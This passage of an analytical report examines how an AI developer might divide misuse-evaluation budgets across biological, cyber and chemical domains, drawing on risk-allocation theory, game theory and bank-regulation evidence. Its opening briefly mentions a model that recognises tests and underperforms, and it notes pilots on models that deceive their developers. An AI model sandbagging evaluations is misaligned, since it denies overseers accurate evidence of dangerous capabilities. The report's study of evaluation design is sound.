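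In an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) adds that any priority list goes wrong when projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated. Two biological tests might each look valuable alone, but a model that recognises tests and underperforms could defeat both, so the second adds less than its score suggests. Cox recommends choosing projects as a set, as an investor would choose a portfolio. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to critics, Brown and Cox (2011) make both complaints about the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, which its defenders had proposed for terrorism.

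The problem is worse when attackers can choose their target. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defense. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. Under a conventional assessment, the defender expects plan B and protects only against that. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't and the attacker will switch to A. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both plans saves 576,000. Misuse of an AI model has this structure whenever attackers can try out the model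 before committing to a plan.

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, analyses a defender who splits a budget between two targets without knowing the attacker's preferences. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the more rewarding target. If both targets receive money at the optimum, the marginal reductions in expected loss are in the same ratio as the marginal costs, much as in the first derivation above. If one target is worth far less than the other, the defender may do best to leave it undefended. Bier criticises a US rule that guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain terrorism-preparedness grants. On this view, the tail rule's share of zero for chemical attacks isn't absurd, but a good justification would have to account for the cost and effect of chemical testing.

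Protecting one target can also push attacks towards another, so a defender can overprotect a target that is cheap to secure. For example, if halving the probability of a cyberattack led one in a hundred of the thwarted attackers to switch to biology, the probability of a biological attack would rise from 0.002 to 0.0021. Expected loss would still fall, by $0.4 billion instead of $0.5 billion, but TVaR at 99% would rise by $9.5 billion. If one in twenty switched, expected loss would not fall at all. Such switching is probably rare between domains, since a criminal who wants a ransom has little use for a pathogen. Attackers could more easily switch methods within a domain, or move to another company's model. Bier also finds that one central defender does better than separate defenders for each target, which is a reason for a developer not to let each evaluation team plan only for its own domain.

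### What a test result is worth

An evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result. As Brown and Cox put it, "information that cannot change decisions has no value". In their example, the initial estimates are 30% for plan A and 60% for plan B. Research that moved A to either 25% or 35%, and B to either 40% or 80%, would be worthless, because the attacker would choose B every time.

Suppose a developer must decide whether to install safeguards that cost 1 unit in each domain. They avoid $A$ units of harm if the model has the dangerous capability, which has probability $q$, and none otherwise. Without a test, the developer installs them if $qA$ exceeds 1. A perfect test lets the developer install them only when they are needed. For $A$ above 1, its value is

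$$\min\{\,q(A-1),\; 1-q\,\}.$$

The first quantity applies if the developer would otherwise have installed no safeguards, and the second if it would have installed them anyway and sometimes wasted the money.

| Domain | Chance of capability | Harm avoided if capable | Decision without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 95% | 20 | Install | 0.05 |
| Cyber | 30% | 2 | Don't install | 0.3 |

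The expected harm at stake is 19 for biology and 0.6 for cyber, but the cyber test is worth six times as much as the biology test. The developer will install the biological safeguards anyway, so the biology test offers only a 5% chance of saving their cost. In general, a test is worth most when the decision is close. If the biological capability had a probability of 5%, a perfect test for it would be worth 0.95, more than any cyber test could be with these stakes. The size of the risk therefore affects a test's value only in combination with the developer's uncertainty.

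Real tests are far from perfect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that an evaluation can show what a model can do but cannot rule out that it can do more. Its best example concerns buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these vulnerabilities. After other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

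This limitation especially affects the biological test. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real capability. A negative result would justify leaving out the safeguards only if it brought the probability of the capability below 5%. Because that probability starts at 95%, the test would have to detect more than 99.7% of dangerous models. A less sensitive test has no value for this decision because its result couldn't change it. A cyber test that catches half of dangerous models still has half the value of a perfect one, because a positive result changes what the developer does.

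The calculation covers only one decision, and biological tests can inform others, such as which safeguards to build or how strong they need to be. Barnett and Thiergart also value evaluations as shared evidence for debates about regulation. These uses could justify a large biological budget, but someone would have to argue for them separately because they don't follow from the domain's contribution to TVaR.

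The cost of a test matters too. European law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, consider what this means for the tests regulators can require of AI developers. They compare three cyber benchmarks. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which piece of code contains the flaw, BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up, and CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. They suggest starting with the cheapest and moving to a more expensive one only if the result is inconclusive or worrying, on the grounds that a model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one.

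That inference is reasonable when the evaluators have given the model at least as much help as an attacker could. The buffer-overflow results show how badly it can fail when they haven't. If they meet that condition, testing in stages is a better use of money than giving each domain a fixed share, because a clear early result frees the rest of the budget.

### How much detection a budget buys

To connect money with the chance of noticing a danger, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale of severity. Tests have a sensitivity $r(u)$ at each level $u$, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If a model has reached level $y$, the probability that the tests have missed its crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is

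$$\exp\Bigl(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\Bigr).$$

With a constant sensitivity $k$, the estimate eventually trails the truth by about $1/k$ on average.

The paper's illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that tests never give false alarms. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. If the tests cover the whole scale, even fairly weak ones have less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If the evaluators can't afford good tests above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to 40% for the weak tests, and it is about 10% even for tests four times as sensitive. If all the good tests are above level 6, the evaluators have a poor idea of the danger until the model is past the threshold. The paper therefore recommends mixing tests near a model's current level with tests well beyond it. A rule for dividing money among domains doesn't address this choice, which each team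 has to make with whatever it receives.

Bova and colleagues suggest, as a simple case, that sensitivity grows in proportion to the money spent. The chance of missing a danger then falls exponentially, which has a surprising effect on the best division of a budget. Return to the illustrative example and suppose that harm occurs only if the tests miss the capability, and that each million dollars spent on a domain cuts the chance of a miss by 18%. Without any testing, the expected losses are $2 billion for biology, $1 billion for cyber and $0.1 billion for chemical attacks. To minimise the total expected loss, the developer should spend until the remaining losses are equal in every funded domain:

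$$2e^{-0.2\,b_{\text{bio}}}=e^{-0.2\,b_{\text{cyber}}}.$$

With $24 million, biology gets $13.7 million and cyber gets $10.3 million. Chemical testing gets nothing because its expected loss is already below the $0.13 billion that remains in each of the other two domains. It would receive money only once the total budget passed $26.5 million. Biology has twice the risk of cyber but gets only $3.5 million more, however large the budget becomes. Under these assumptions, the best spending on a domain rises with the logarithm of its risk, so a proportional rule overspends on the largest domain once the budget is big enough.

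A later paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), simulates how budget cuts delay detection. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, and assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months. A test costs roughly twice as much to run when the task is twice as long. When money is short, the evaluators drop the longest tasks first. Because those tasks account for so much of the cost, halving the budget only cuts the maximum task length by about half.

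The damage from a budget cut depends on how the evaluators score the remaining tasks. The threshold was set at tasks of about twelve days, and a weighted average of success rates detected it late or never unless the budget was nearly complete. Fitting a curve of success against task length, a method proposed by the evaluation organisation METR, worked well even after large cuts, because the curve extends to tasks that nobody ran. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since the simulated models follow a curve of the same kind. The seven-month trend comes from early-2025 data, and if progress is faster, the same delay in months allows a larger gain in capability. Still, the result suggests that better statistics might help a team with a reduced share recover some of what it lost.

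### Moving tests to where failures appear

A developer can also leave part of the budget undivided and decide where to spend it as results come in. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (September 2026), Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this idea on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, from looking up a flight to making an irreversible payment. They recorded 824 trials of an agent based on GPT-4o, then replayed them 30 times in random order to compare ways of choosing the next trial.

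The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws a rate at random from every distribution, multiplies each rate by a score from 1 to 5 for how serious a failure would be, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then uses the outcome to update that scenario's distribution. An untried scenario has a wide distribution, so the rate drawn for it is sometimes high enough that the scenario is run. One version also predicts failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment.

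With only 50 trials, that version found 86% of the failures, weighted by seriousness, that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for spreading the trials evenly. Much of the difference came from the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took up 34% of the evenly spread trials and 3% of the adaptive ones. A simpler method, ranking scenarios by seriousness times observed failure rate, reached 82%. By 700 trials, the adaptive methods had found nearly everything, and spreading trials evenly had reached 81%.

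Airline errors are very different from catastrophic misuse. They are frequent and easy to observe, whereas a laboratory study with novices may take weeks to give one result. The seriousness scores also came from fixed rules, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a bad score could leave an important scenario with too few tests. They add that a scenario with few trials and no failures is unexamined, and that nobody should treat it as safe.

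The measure of success is a bigger problem for decisions about safeguards, because it gives as much credit for the fifth failure of a scenario as for the first. Once tests have produced clear evidence that a model can help with an attack, a developer who will install safeguards on that evidence gains nothing from repeating the result. An adaptive scheme for misuse testing would have to reward results that could still change a decision, and it would often shift testing away from a domain just as the evidence of danger there became strongest.

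## How the rule changes what evaluation teams report

The tail rule uses loss estimates, and the people best placed to estimate the risk in a domain are usually those who test for it. If tail contributions set their budgets, their own estimates would determine their funding. Whether they gain from a high estimate or a low one depends on which of the three kinds of budget the developer divides.

### Who tests, who pays and who controls access

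*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of them. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

Developers also largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results become public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). They have reportedly limited outsiders' access to details of the model and demanded results at very short notice. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model,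 shortly before its release.

This began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less access than OpenAI had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded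 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week arrangement. Both pilots cover models that deceive or undermine their developers, but not misuse.

Internal evaluators depend on the developer for their jobs as well as their budgets. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

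Some outside evaluators refuse developers' money. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free access to their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation, also declines cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. Computing time is part of a developer's spending budget, so even these organisations would have a stake in how that budget was divided.

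Applying the tail rule to outside evaluators would also conflict with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories. It says that evaluators working inside a developer should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Tail-share funding would be such a reward whenever an evaluator's results went into the loss model. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 similarly requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. A developer could more easily apply the rule to its own staff, but it would then need somebody else to check their figures. Few people could do so, because outside evaluators specialise. For instance, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists SecureBio for biological risks and Apollo Research for deception.

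### When funding follows measured risk

The table gives the illustrative example's tail contributions at the 99% level, in billions of dollars, first with accurate figures and then with one report changed at a time.

| Report | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | 200 | 40 | 0 | 240 |
| Chemical loss of 60 instead of 10 | 200 | 0 | 48 | 248 |
| Cyber loss of 9 instead of 50 | 200 | 0 | 8 | 208 |
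| Biological probability of 0.1% instead of 0.2% | 100 | 45 | 0 | 145 |

The chemical team gets no money if it reports accurate figures. If it instead reports that an attack would cost 60 billion dollars, years with a chemical attack rank above years with a cyberattack and fill the part of the tail not taken up by years with a biological attack. Chemical attacks then account for 19.4% of TVaR and cyberattacks for none of it. On a budget of 24 million dollars, the chemical team gains 4.6 million and the cyber team loses its entire 4 million, although nobody has learned anything new about cyberattacks.

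The cyber team could win the money back by reporting a loss of 61 billion, and the chemical team could respond by reporting 62 billion. The arithmetic sets no limit on these increases, so they would stop at the largest loss a reviewer was willing to believe.

The chemical and cyber teams gain much more by exaggerating the damage from attacks than by exaggerating how often they happen. The chemical team could report ten times as many attacks at 10 billion dollars each and still get nothing. The cyber team's share would stay at 16.7% if it doubled its reported frequency, but would rise to 28.6% if it doubled its reported loss. Only the biological team gains from reporting a higher probability, because all of its events are already in the tail. Exaggerated damage is also harder to disprove, because outsiders can count cyberattacks but have far less evidence about how bad the worst one could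 be.

Any central budget that relies on what units report about themselves has a version of this problem. Alpcan (2018), in *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management*, models a risk manager who divides a limited sum in subsidies among an organisation's divisions. To set the best subsidies, the manager must know how much each division benefits from its own security spending, and a division can get a larger subsidy by misstating this. The divisions in the model know how much they benefit, whereas an evaluation team estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can report the top of a wide range without saying anything it knows to be false.

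The results a team reports depend on its effort as much as its honesty. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows was 5% at first and 71% with better tools, and both reports were truthful. A team whose funding rises with measured danger has a reason to build the better tools, which is the best argument for dividing a spending budget by tail contributions. Evaluators who find a serious danger may delay a release that their employer wants, and the rule would give them more funding in return.

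Suppose the cyber team discovers that the model could help with an attack on a power grid, and that such an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause 400 billion dollars in losses. Cyber's tail contribution rises from 40 to 75 billion dollars, and its share rises from 16.7% to 27.3%. The team gains about 2.5 million dollars, which it can spend on investigating the new danger. A rule that divided money by headcount or by last year's budget would give it nothing extra.

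However, the rule can cut a team's budget when the team finds that a risk is lower than believed or helps to reduce it. If the biological team shows that attacks are half as likely as previously thought, its share falls from 83.3% to 69% and it loses 3.4 million dollars. It loses the same amount if it makes attacks half as likely by helping to design a better safeguard, even though this lowers TVaR by 95 billion. The cyber team could halve the frequency of cyberattacks without losing any money, because its contribution to TVaR would stay at 40 billion, but that work wouldn't lower total TVaR at all.

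The rule also discourages some honest experiments. A trial of novices in a laboratory can reveal an alarming capability or, like Active Site's, find no sign that the model helps. A manager who expects to find no sign of help can protect the team's budget by not running the trial. But either result could change what the developer does, so a team that avoids reassuring tests deprives the developer of evidence it could act on.

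### When measured risk costs money, or buys permission

Under a risk charge, the incentives reverse. If the cyber team reports a loss of $9 billion instead of $50 billion, the cyber years rank below the chemical years and drop out of the tail. The cyber contribution falls from $40 billion to zero, and the chemical contribution rises from zero to $8 billion. Most of the risk that the cyber team no longer reports disappears from the total, which falls from $240 billion to $208 billion. The chemical team could then report a loss of $8 billion, leaving cyber with a contribution of $7.2 billion, and the two teams could keep lowering their reported losses until only biological attacks appeared in the developer's accounts.

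If the charge fell on the product managers who sell access to the model, they would have a reason to influence the tests. They could give the evaluators two weeks instead of two months, or a version of the model without the tools that attackers would use. Nobody would have to falsify a result, because a rushed test of a capable model often finds little. Outside evaluators already face shortages of time and access, and these shortages would lower the charge.

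A developer can choose roughly between the two systems by deciding which mistakes it prefers. Overstating risk wastes money and may delay a useful product, while understating it can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A spending budget is therefore the safer system for evaluation teams, provided that their loss estimates affect only how much testing they can afford. If the developer also uses exaggerated estimates to decide which safeguards to install, it could divert protection from a domain that needs it more.

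Dividing a risk allowance in proportion to tail contributions has an even odder result, because the domain that worries the developer most gets the largest allowance for having contributed the most risk. Suppose the developer wants to halve TVaR to 120 billion dollars and divides this limit in proportion to current contributions. Biological attacks may then contribute 100 billion, cyberattacks 20 billion and chemical attacks nothing. If the biological team had already halved the probability of an attack, its allowance would have been only 82.8 billion.

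Which estimate benefits a team also depends on timing. A high estimate leads to a larger allowance before the developer sets the limits, but a low one makes it easier to stay within them afterwards. A team that overstated its risk before the limits were set and later corrected the figure would appear to have reduced its risk, even if only the estimate had changed.

### Reporting more risk to pay less

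Under the tail rule, a higher reported loss usually brings a larger share, as in the examples so far, but not always. Holden points out that a manager can cheat a VaR-based allocation by promising money to charity if the worst happens. In Holden's example, two risks lose 200 and 100, and the smaller risk bears the whole allocation. If its manager pledged slightly more than 100, that risk would become the larger one and its allocation would fall from 100 to zero.

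TVaR allows a milder version of the same trick. Suppose the cyber team, under a risk charge, adds a scenario to its report in which every chemical attack also disrupts computer systems, causing 41 billion dollars in losses. Years with a chemical attack now have a total loss of 51 billion and outrank ordinary cyber years. They fill 0.8 percentage points of the tail, so cyber contributes 32.8 billion instead of 40 billion, and chemical attacks contribute 8 billion instead of nothing. The cyber team's charge falls by 18% even though it has reported more risk.

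This also weakens the favourable case for a spending budget. If the combined scenario were real, the cyber team would lose funding by discovering it, because its share would fall from 16.7% to 13.6%. Yet combined attacks are among the things a developer would most like its teams to look for.

Csóka and Pintér proved that no allocation rule can both avoid this kind of problem and keep the tail rule's main guarantee for every set of divisions and every coherent risk measure. That guarantee is core compatibility, which combines full allocation with Denault's "no undercut" axiom. Strong monotonicity, the property that would prevent the problem, requires that a division's charge not increase if neither its risk on its own nor the risk it adds to any group of other divisions increases.

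The proof uses the Shapley value, which assigns each division the average amount it adds to total risk over all the orders in which the divisions could join the firm. Young had shown in 1985 that only the Shapley value divides the total in full, treats identical players equally and is strongly monotonic. That theorem covered all cooperative games, and uniqueness over all games does not guarantee uniqueness over a smaller class, so Csóka and Pintér proved it again for the games that coherent risk measures can produce. They then supposed that some rule was both core compatible and strongly monotonic. Averaging that rule over every way of relabelling the divisions would keep both properties and add equal treatment, so the averaged rule would have to be the Shapley value.

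However, the Shapley value is not always core compatible. In one counterexample, pooling brings a benefit of 1 whenever division 2 joins division 1, division 3 or both, and no benefit otherwise. The Shapley value gives division 2 a benefit of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. Divisions 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, but they could get 1 by pooling without division 3.

A second example shows that the problem affects reporting. It has five divisions and nineteen equally likely outcomes, with risk measured by the largest loss, which here is the same as TVaR at any confidence level above about 95%. One division reports a result that is worse by 3 in a single outcome, and the firm's total risk rises by 1. Only one core-compatible allocation exists before the change and only one after it, and the division's charge is 1 lower in the second, so every core-compatible rule must reward the worse report.

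The theorem still allows both properties to hold for a particular set of numbers. In the illustrative example, the Shapley value charges biological attacks 194.7 billion dollars, cyberattacks 40.7 billion and chemical attacks 4.7 billion, and no group would save by leaving. If the cyber group adds the scenario in which chemical attacks also disrupt computers, its charge rises to 41.1 billion, as it should. But a developer can't promise that both properties will keep holding as its estimates change. Csóka and Pintér cite simulations with three or four divisions in which the Shapley value was not core compatible in about 40–60% of cases.

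The theorem is less of an obstacle for a spending budget than it looks, because evaluation teams have little use for the "no undercut" axiom. A developer could therefore give up core compatibility with little loss and choose a strongly monotonic rule. If the budget rose and fell with measured risk, a team that reported larger losses would then never lose funding in absolute terms, although a fixed budget would complicate this. The rule would still reward exaggeration, because the same property that encourages people to reduce risk when they are charged for it encourages them to make risk look high when they are funded for it.

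### When one team's result changes another's share

The biological team's lower probability in the table also raises the cyber contribution from 40 to 45 billion dollars, because more cyber years fit into the tail when there are fewer biological ones. Under a charge, the cyber team would pay an eighth more because another team had succeeded. Under an allowance, a team could breach its limit without any change in its own risk. If the biological and cyber teams both made attacks rare enough to meet the limits of 100 and 20 billion dollars described above, chemical years would fill the remaining half of the tail, and the chemical contribution would rise from zero to 5 billion dollars, against a limit of zero.

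Insurers know this problem. Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2021), in *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation*, say that practitioners are often reluctant to use Euler allocation because managers may see their capital change, or even rise, for reasons outside their control. They asked whether any rule could prevent this, and considered three properties:

- Vanishing continuity: if all the losses shrink towards zero, so do the amounts allocated.
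- Top-down consistency: the amounts add up to a risk measure of the total loss.
- Shrinking independence: if one unit scales down its losses, the amounts allocated to the others stay the same.

The only rule with all three properties allocates to each unit its expected loss. To see why, write $A_i$ for the amount allocated to unit $i$, and scale every other unit's losses down by a factor $\varepsilon$. By shrinking independence, $A_i$ doesn't change. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the total loss approaches $X_i$, so the total to be divided approaches $\rho(X_i)$. The other units' amounts approach zero, because shrinking independence also makes them indifferent to whether unit $i$ shrinks along with the rest. All that remains is

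$$A_i=\rho(X_i).$$

Each unit must therefore receive its stand-alone risk. Since the amounts have to add up to the risk of the total,

$$\rho(X_1)+\dots+\rho(X_n)=\rho(X_1+\dots+X_n)$$

for every possible set of losses. Pooling would never reduce measured risk. If the measure is also continuous, depends only on the distribution of losses and assigns a risk of 1 to a certain loss of 1, it can only be the mean.

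Guan and colleagues relaxed one of the properties by letting the other units' amounts fall, but not rise, when one unit shrinks. With a subadditive measure such as TVaR and a slightly stronger continuity condition, the mean is still the only possible allocation. They then required this weaker property only for losses that rise and fall together very closely, and the allocation for those losses still had to be the mean.

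In the illustrative example, the theorem's condition is narrower than the problem it represents, because shrinking independence concerns only the size of losses. If biological losses fall by half, to 500 billion dollars, cyber still contributes 40 billion. Further reductions raise cyber's contribution only once a biological attack causes smaller losses than a cyberattack. The increase from 40 to 45 billion comes from a change in probability. A similar argument works for probabilities, though, if the other units' losses become ever rarer instead of ever smaller and the first and third properties are adapted accordingly.

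Under the theorem, a developer with a risk charge can base it on expected losses, so that no unit pays for changes elsewhere, or on tail losses, and accept that one unit's charge depends on the others. A developer dividing a fixed spending budget doesn't have this choice, because when one team's share falls, another's has to rise, even if the budget is divided by expected loss. Halving the biological probability would then raise the cyber share from 32% to 48%, a larger increase in percentage points than the one from 16.7% to 31% under the tail rule.

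### Work that helps every domain

Under a fixed spending budget, a team may get nothing for safety work that helps several domains, even though some of the most useful work is of this kind. For example, a cyber team might write software that helps a model use tools during a test, and biological evaluators could use it too. A filter that spots suspicious accounts could stop attackers of every kind.

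If a common safeguard halves every loss, TVaR falls from 240 to 120 billion dollars, but the biological share stays at 83.3% and the cyber share at 16.7%. The team that built the safeguard has spent part of its budget on it and gets the same budget next year. If the safeguard instead halves the probability of every attack, the biological share falls to 69% and the cyber share rises to 31%. The cyber team would then profit from building it, and the biological team would lose 3.4 million dollars.

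A team can also lose funding by sharing a test method. Suppose the cyber team gives its software to the biological team, whose better tests then raise the estimated probability of an attack from 0.2% to 0.3%. The cyber team's share of the budget falls from 16.7% to 10.4%, or from $4 million to $2.5 million, even though its software helped give the developer a more accurate estimate of its largest risk.

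A risk charge also discourages shared work, because the team that builds a safeguard keeps only part of the saving. Suppose the charge is $100,000 for each billion of tail contribution, or $24 million in total, and a safeguard that halves every loss costs $3 million to build. The safeguard would save the developer's units $12 million, of which $10 million would go to biology and $2 million to cyber. Biology would build it alone but cyber wouldn't, so whether it gets built depends on which team has the necessary skills.

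Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied the general form of this problem. Several people each choose how hard to work, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and they divide all of their joint output $x$ among themselves. Person $i$ receives $s_i(x)$ and incurs disutility $v_i(a_i)$ from effort $a_i$. Holmstrom proved that no way of dividing the output makes everybody choose the efficient level of effort.

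For a smooth sharing rule, the reason takes two lines. Effort is efficient when one more unit produces exactly as much as it costs, and each person stops when one more unit brings in exactly as much as it costs that person:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i), \qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i).$$

Both conditions can hold only if $s_i'(x)=1$ for everyone, which means that each person receives the whole of each additional dollar. But the shares add up to $x$, so their slopes add up to 1, and with two or more people they can't all equal 1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because it relies on the slopes of a rule which might have jumps or kinks, and gives a complete proof. Suppose output falls slightly because somebody has worked less. Since nobody knows who it was, each person's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred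 them from working less. With three people, total pay must fall by about three times as much as output did, which is impossible if they always divide exactly what they produce.

Holmstrom's result applies fairly directly to shared safeguards under a risk charge, where the output is the reduction in the total charge and the tail rule divides all of it among the teams. The result applies less directly to a spending budget, where the total doesn't grow when the teams do good work. That makes the problem worse, since Holmstrom's team members at least receive part of what they add.

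The theorem also assumes that all the money is divided among the team. Holmstrom's solution is for an owner to keep some of it when results are poor. Border gives a simple version in which each person receives a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nobody receives anything if it doesn't, so anyone who slacks loses the whole payment. The scheme assumes that people care only about their average pay, and Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it can fail when they dislike risk. It suits a safety budget even less, because a developer that withheld the money whenever total risk was too high would cut testing just when testing mattered most.

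A more promising exception is to measure more than the total. *Joint Production in Teams* extends Holmstrom's model to several outputs and shows that an efficient scheme that pays out everything generally exists if the number of outputs $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{n-1}<m,$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $d_i$ the number of separate choices that person $i$ makes. With three teams that each choose only how hard to work, the left side is 1.5, so two measured outputs would be enough. If each team also chose how much to share and how honestly to report, it would be 4.5, and the developer would need five. The tail rule already uses a separate loss distribution for each domain, which might seem to provide several outputs. But the teams supply those figures themselves, and the theorem requires outputs that they can affect only through their work.

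## What happened where measured risk decided money or limits

The incentives described so far come from theory and invented numbers, but banks, government agencies and factories have worked under similar arrangements for years. Their records give some idea of how strongly people respond when a risk estimate affects their money. The best evidence comes from banks, which pay for the risk they report. There is much less evidence on people who gain by reporting more risk, as an evaluation team would under the tail rule. None of the cases below involves Euler allocation.

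### Banks that pay for the risk they report

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Until 2007, the amount of capital needed for a corporate loan was largely fixed. The Basel II rules then let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant less capital. In this report's terms, the estimate set a risk charge.

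Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates of default probability affected its capital for some loans but not for others. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, and the estimate affected capital at one bank but not at the other. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of default in the coming year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower.

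The estimates under the new approach were also too low. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimated default rate for these loans was 1.8%, while the actual rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. For the same banks' other loans, the average estimate was 2.6% and the actual rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The interest rates are the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers had to infer them from firms' accounts and could do this for only a small part of the sample.

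The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with the probability of default when that probability is low and more slowly when it is high, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on loans to the safest borrowers. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four groups of equal size.

| Reported default probability | Actual rate divided by reported | Capital required using reported probabilities | Capital required using actual defaults |
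|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The capital figures are percentages of the unsecured part of each loan. With accurate probabilities, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, or 76% more. The lower requirements also affected where money went. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

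Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The problem was concentrated in loans made after the reform. By 2010, estimates for these loans understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before the reform. Competition could innocently explain part of this gap. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks end up with the loans whose risk they have underestimated. An evaluation team's estimates could drift in a similar way, without anyone altering a result, if the team gradually chose the tests and attack scenarios that were best for its budget.

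*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares 15 banks' risk estimates for large American loans with each other instead of with later defaults. The 14,870 loans, from 2010 to 2013, were syndicated, meaning that several banks each provided part of the money. The study compares each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

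Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time to test whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic or more willing to take risks, and found that a bank's estimates still moved with its capital. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, so these banks may have left some of what they knew out of the reported figures. But comparing estimates with the median can't show which banks were right. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large differences among nine American banks' default estimates, but only a few of the banks were systematically high or low, so much of the disagreement could be honest.

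The two larger studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was greatest among the safest borrowers, whereas in the American data the link between bias and low capital was stronger for riskier ones. Behn and colleagues argue from the shape of the Basel formula that a small understatement saves the most capital on a safe loan, and Plosser and Santos argue from the same formula that a risky loan needs a larger understatement to save the same amount. Both arguments can be true, particularly since the German comparison is mostly in proportions and the American one in percentage points. But if the formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of a motive.

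A more useful finding for AI is that the American bias was smaller for publicly traded borrowers. These firms publish accounts and often have credit ratings, which leaves a bank less discretion. But there is hardly any public information to constrain an estimate of catastrophic misuse.

### Checking value-at-risk against daily losses

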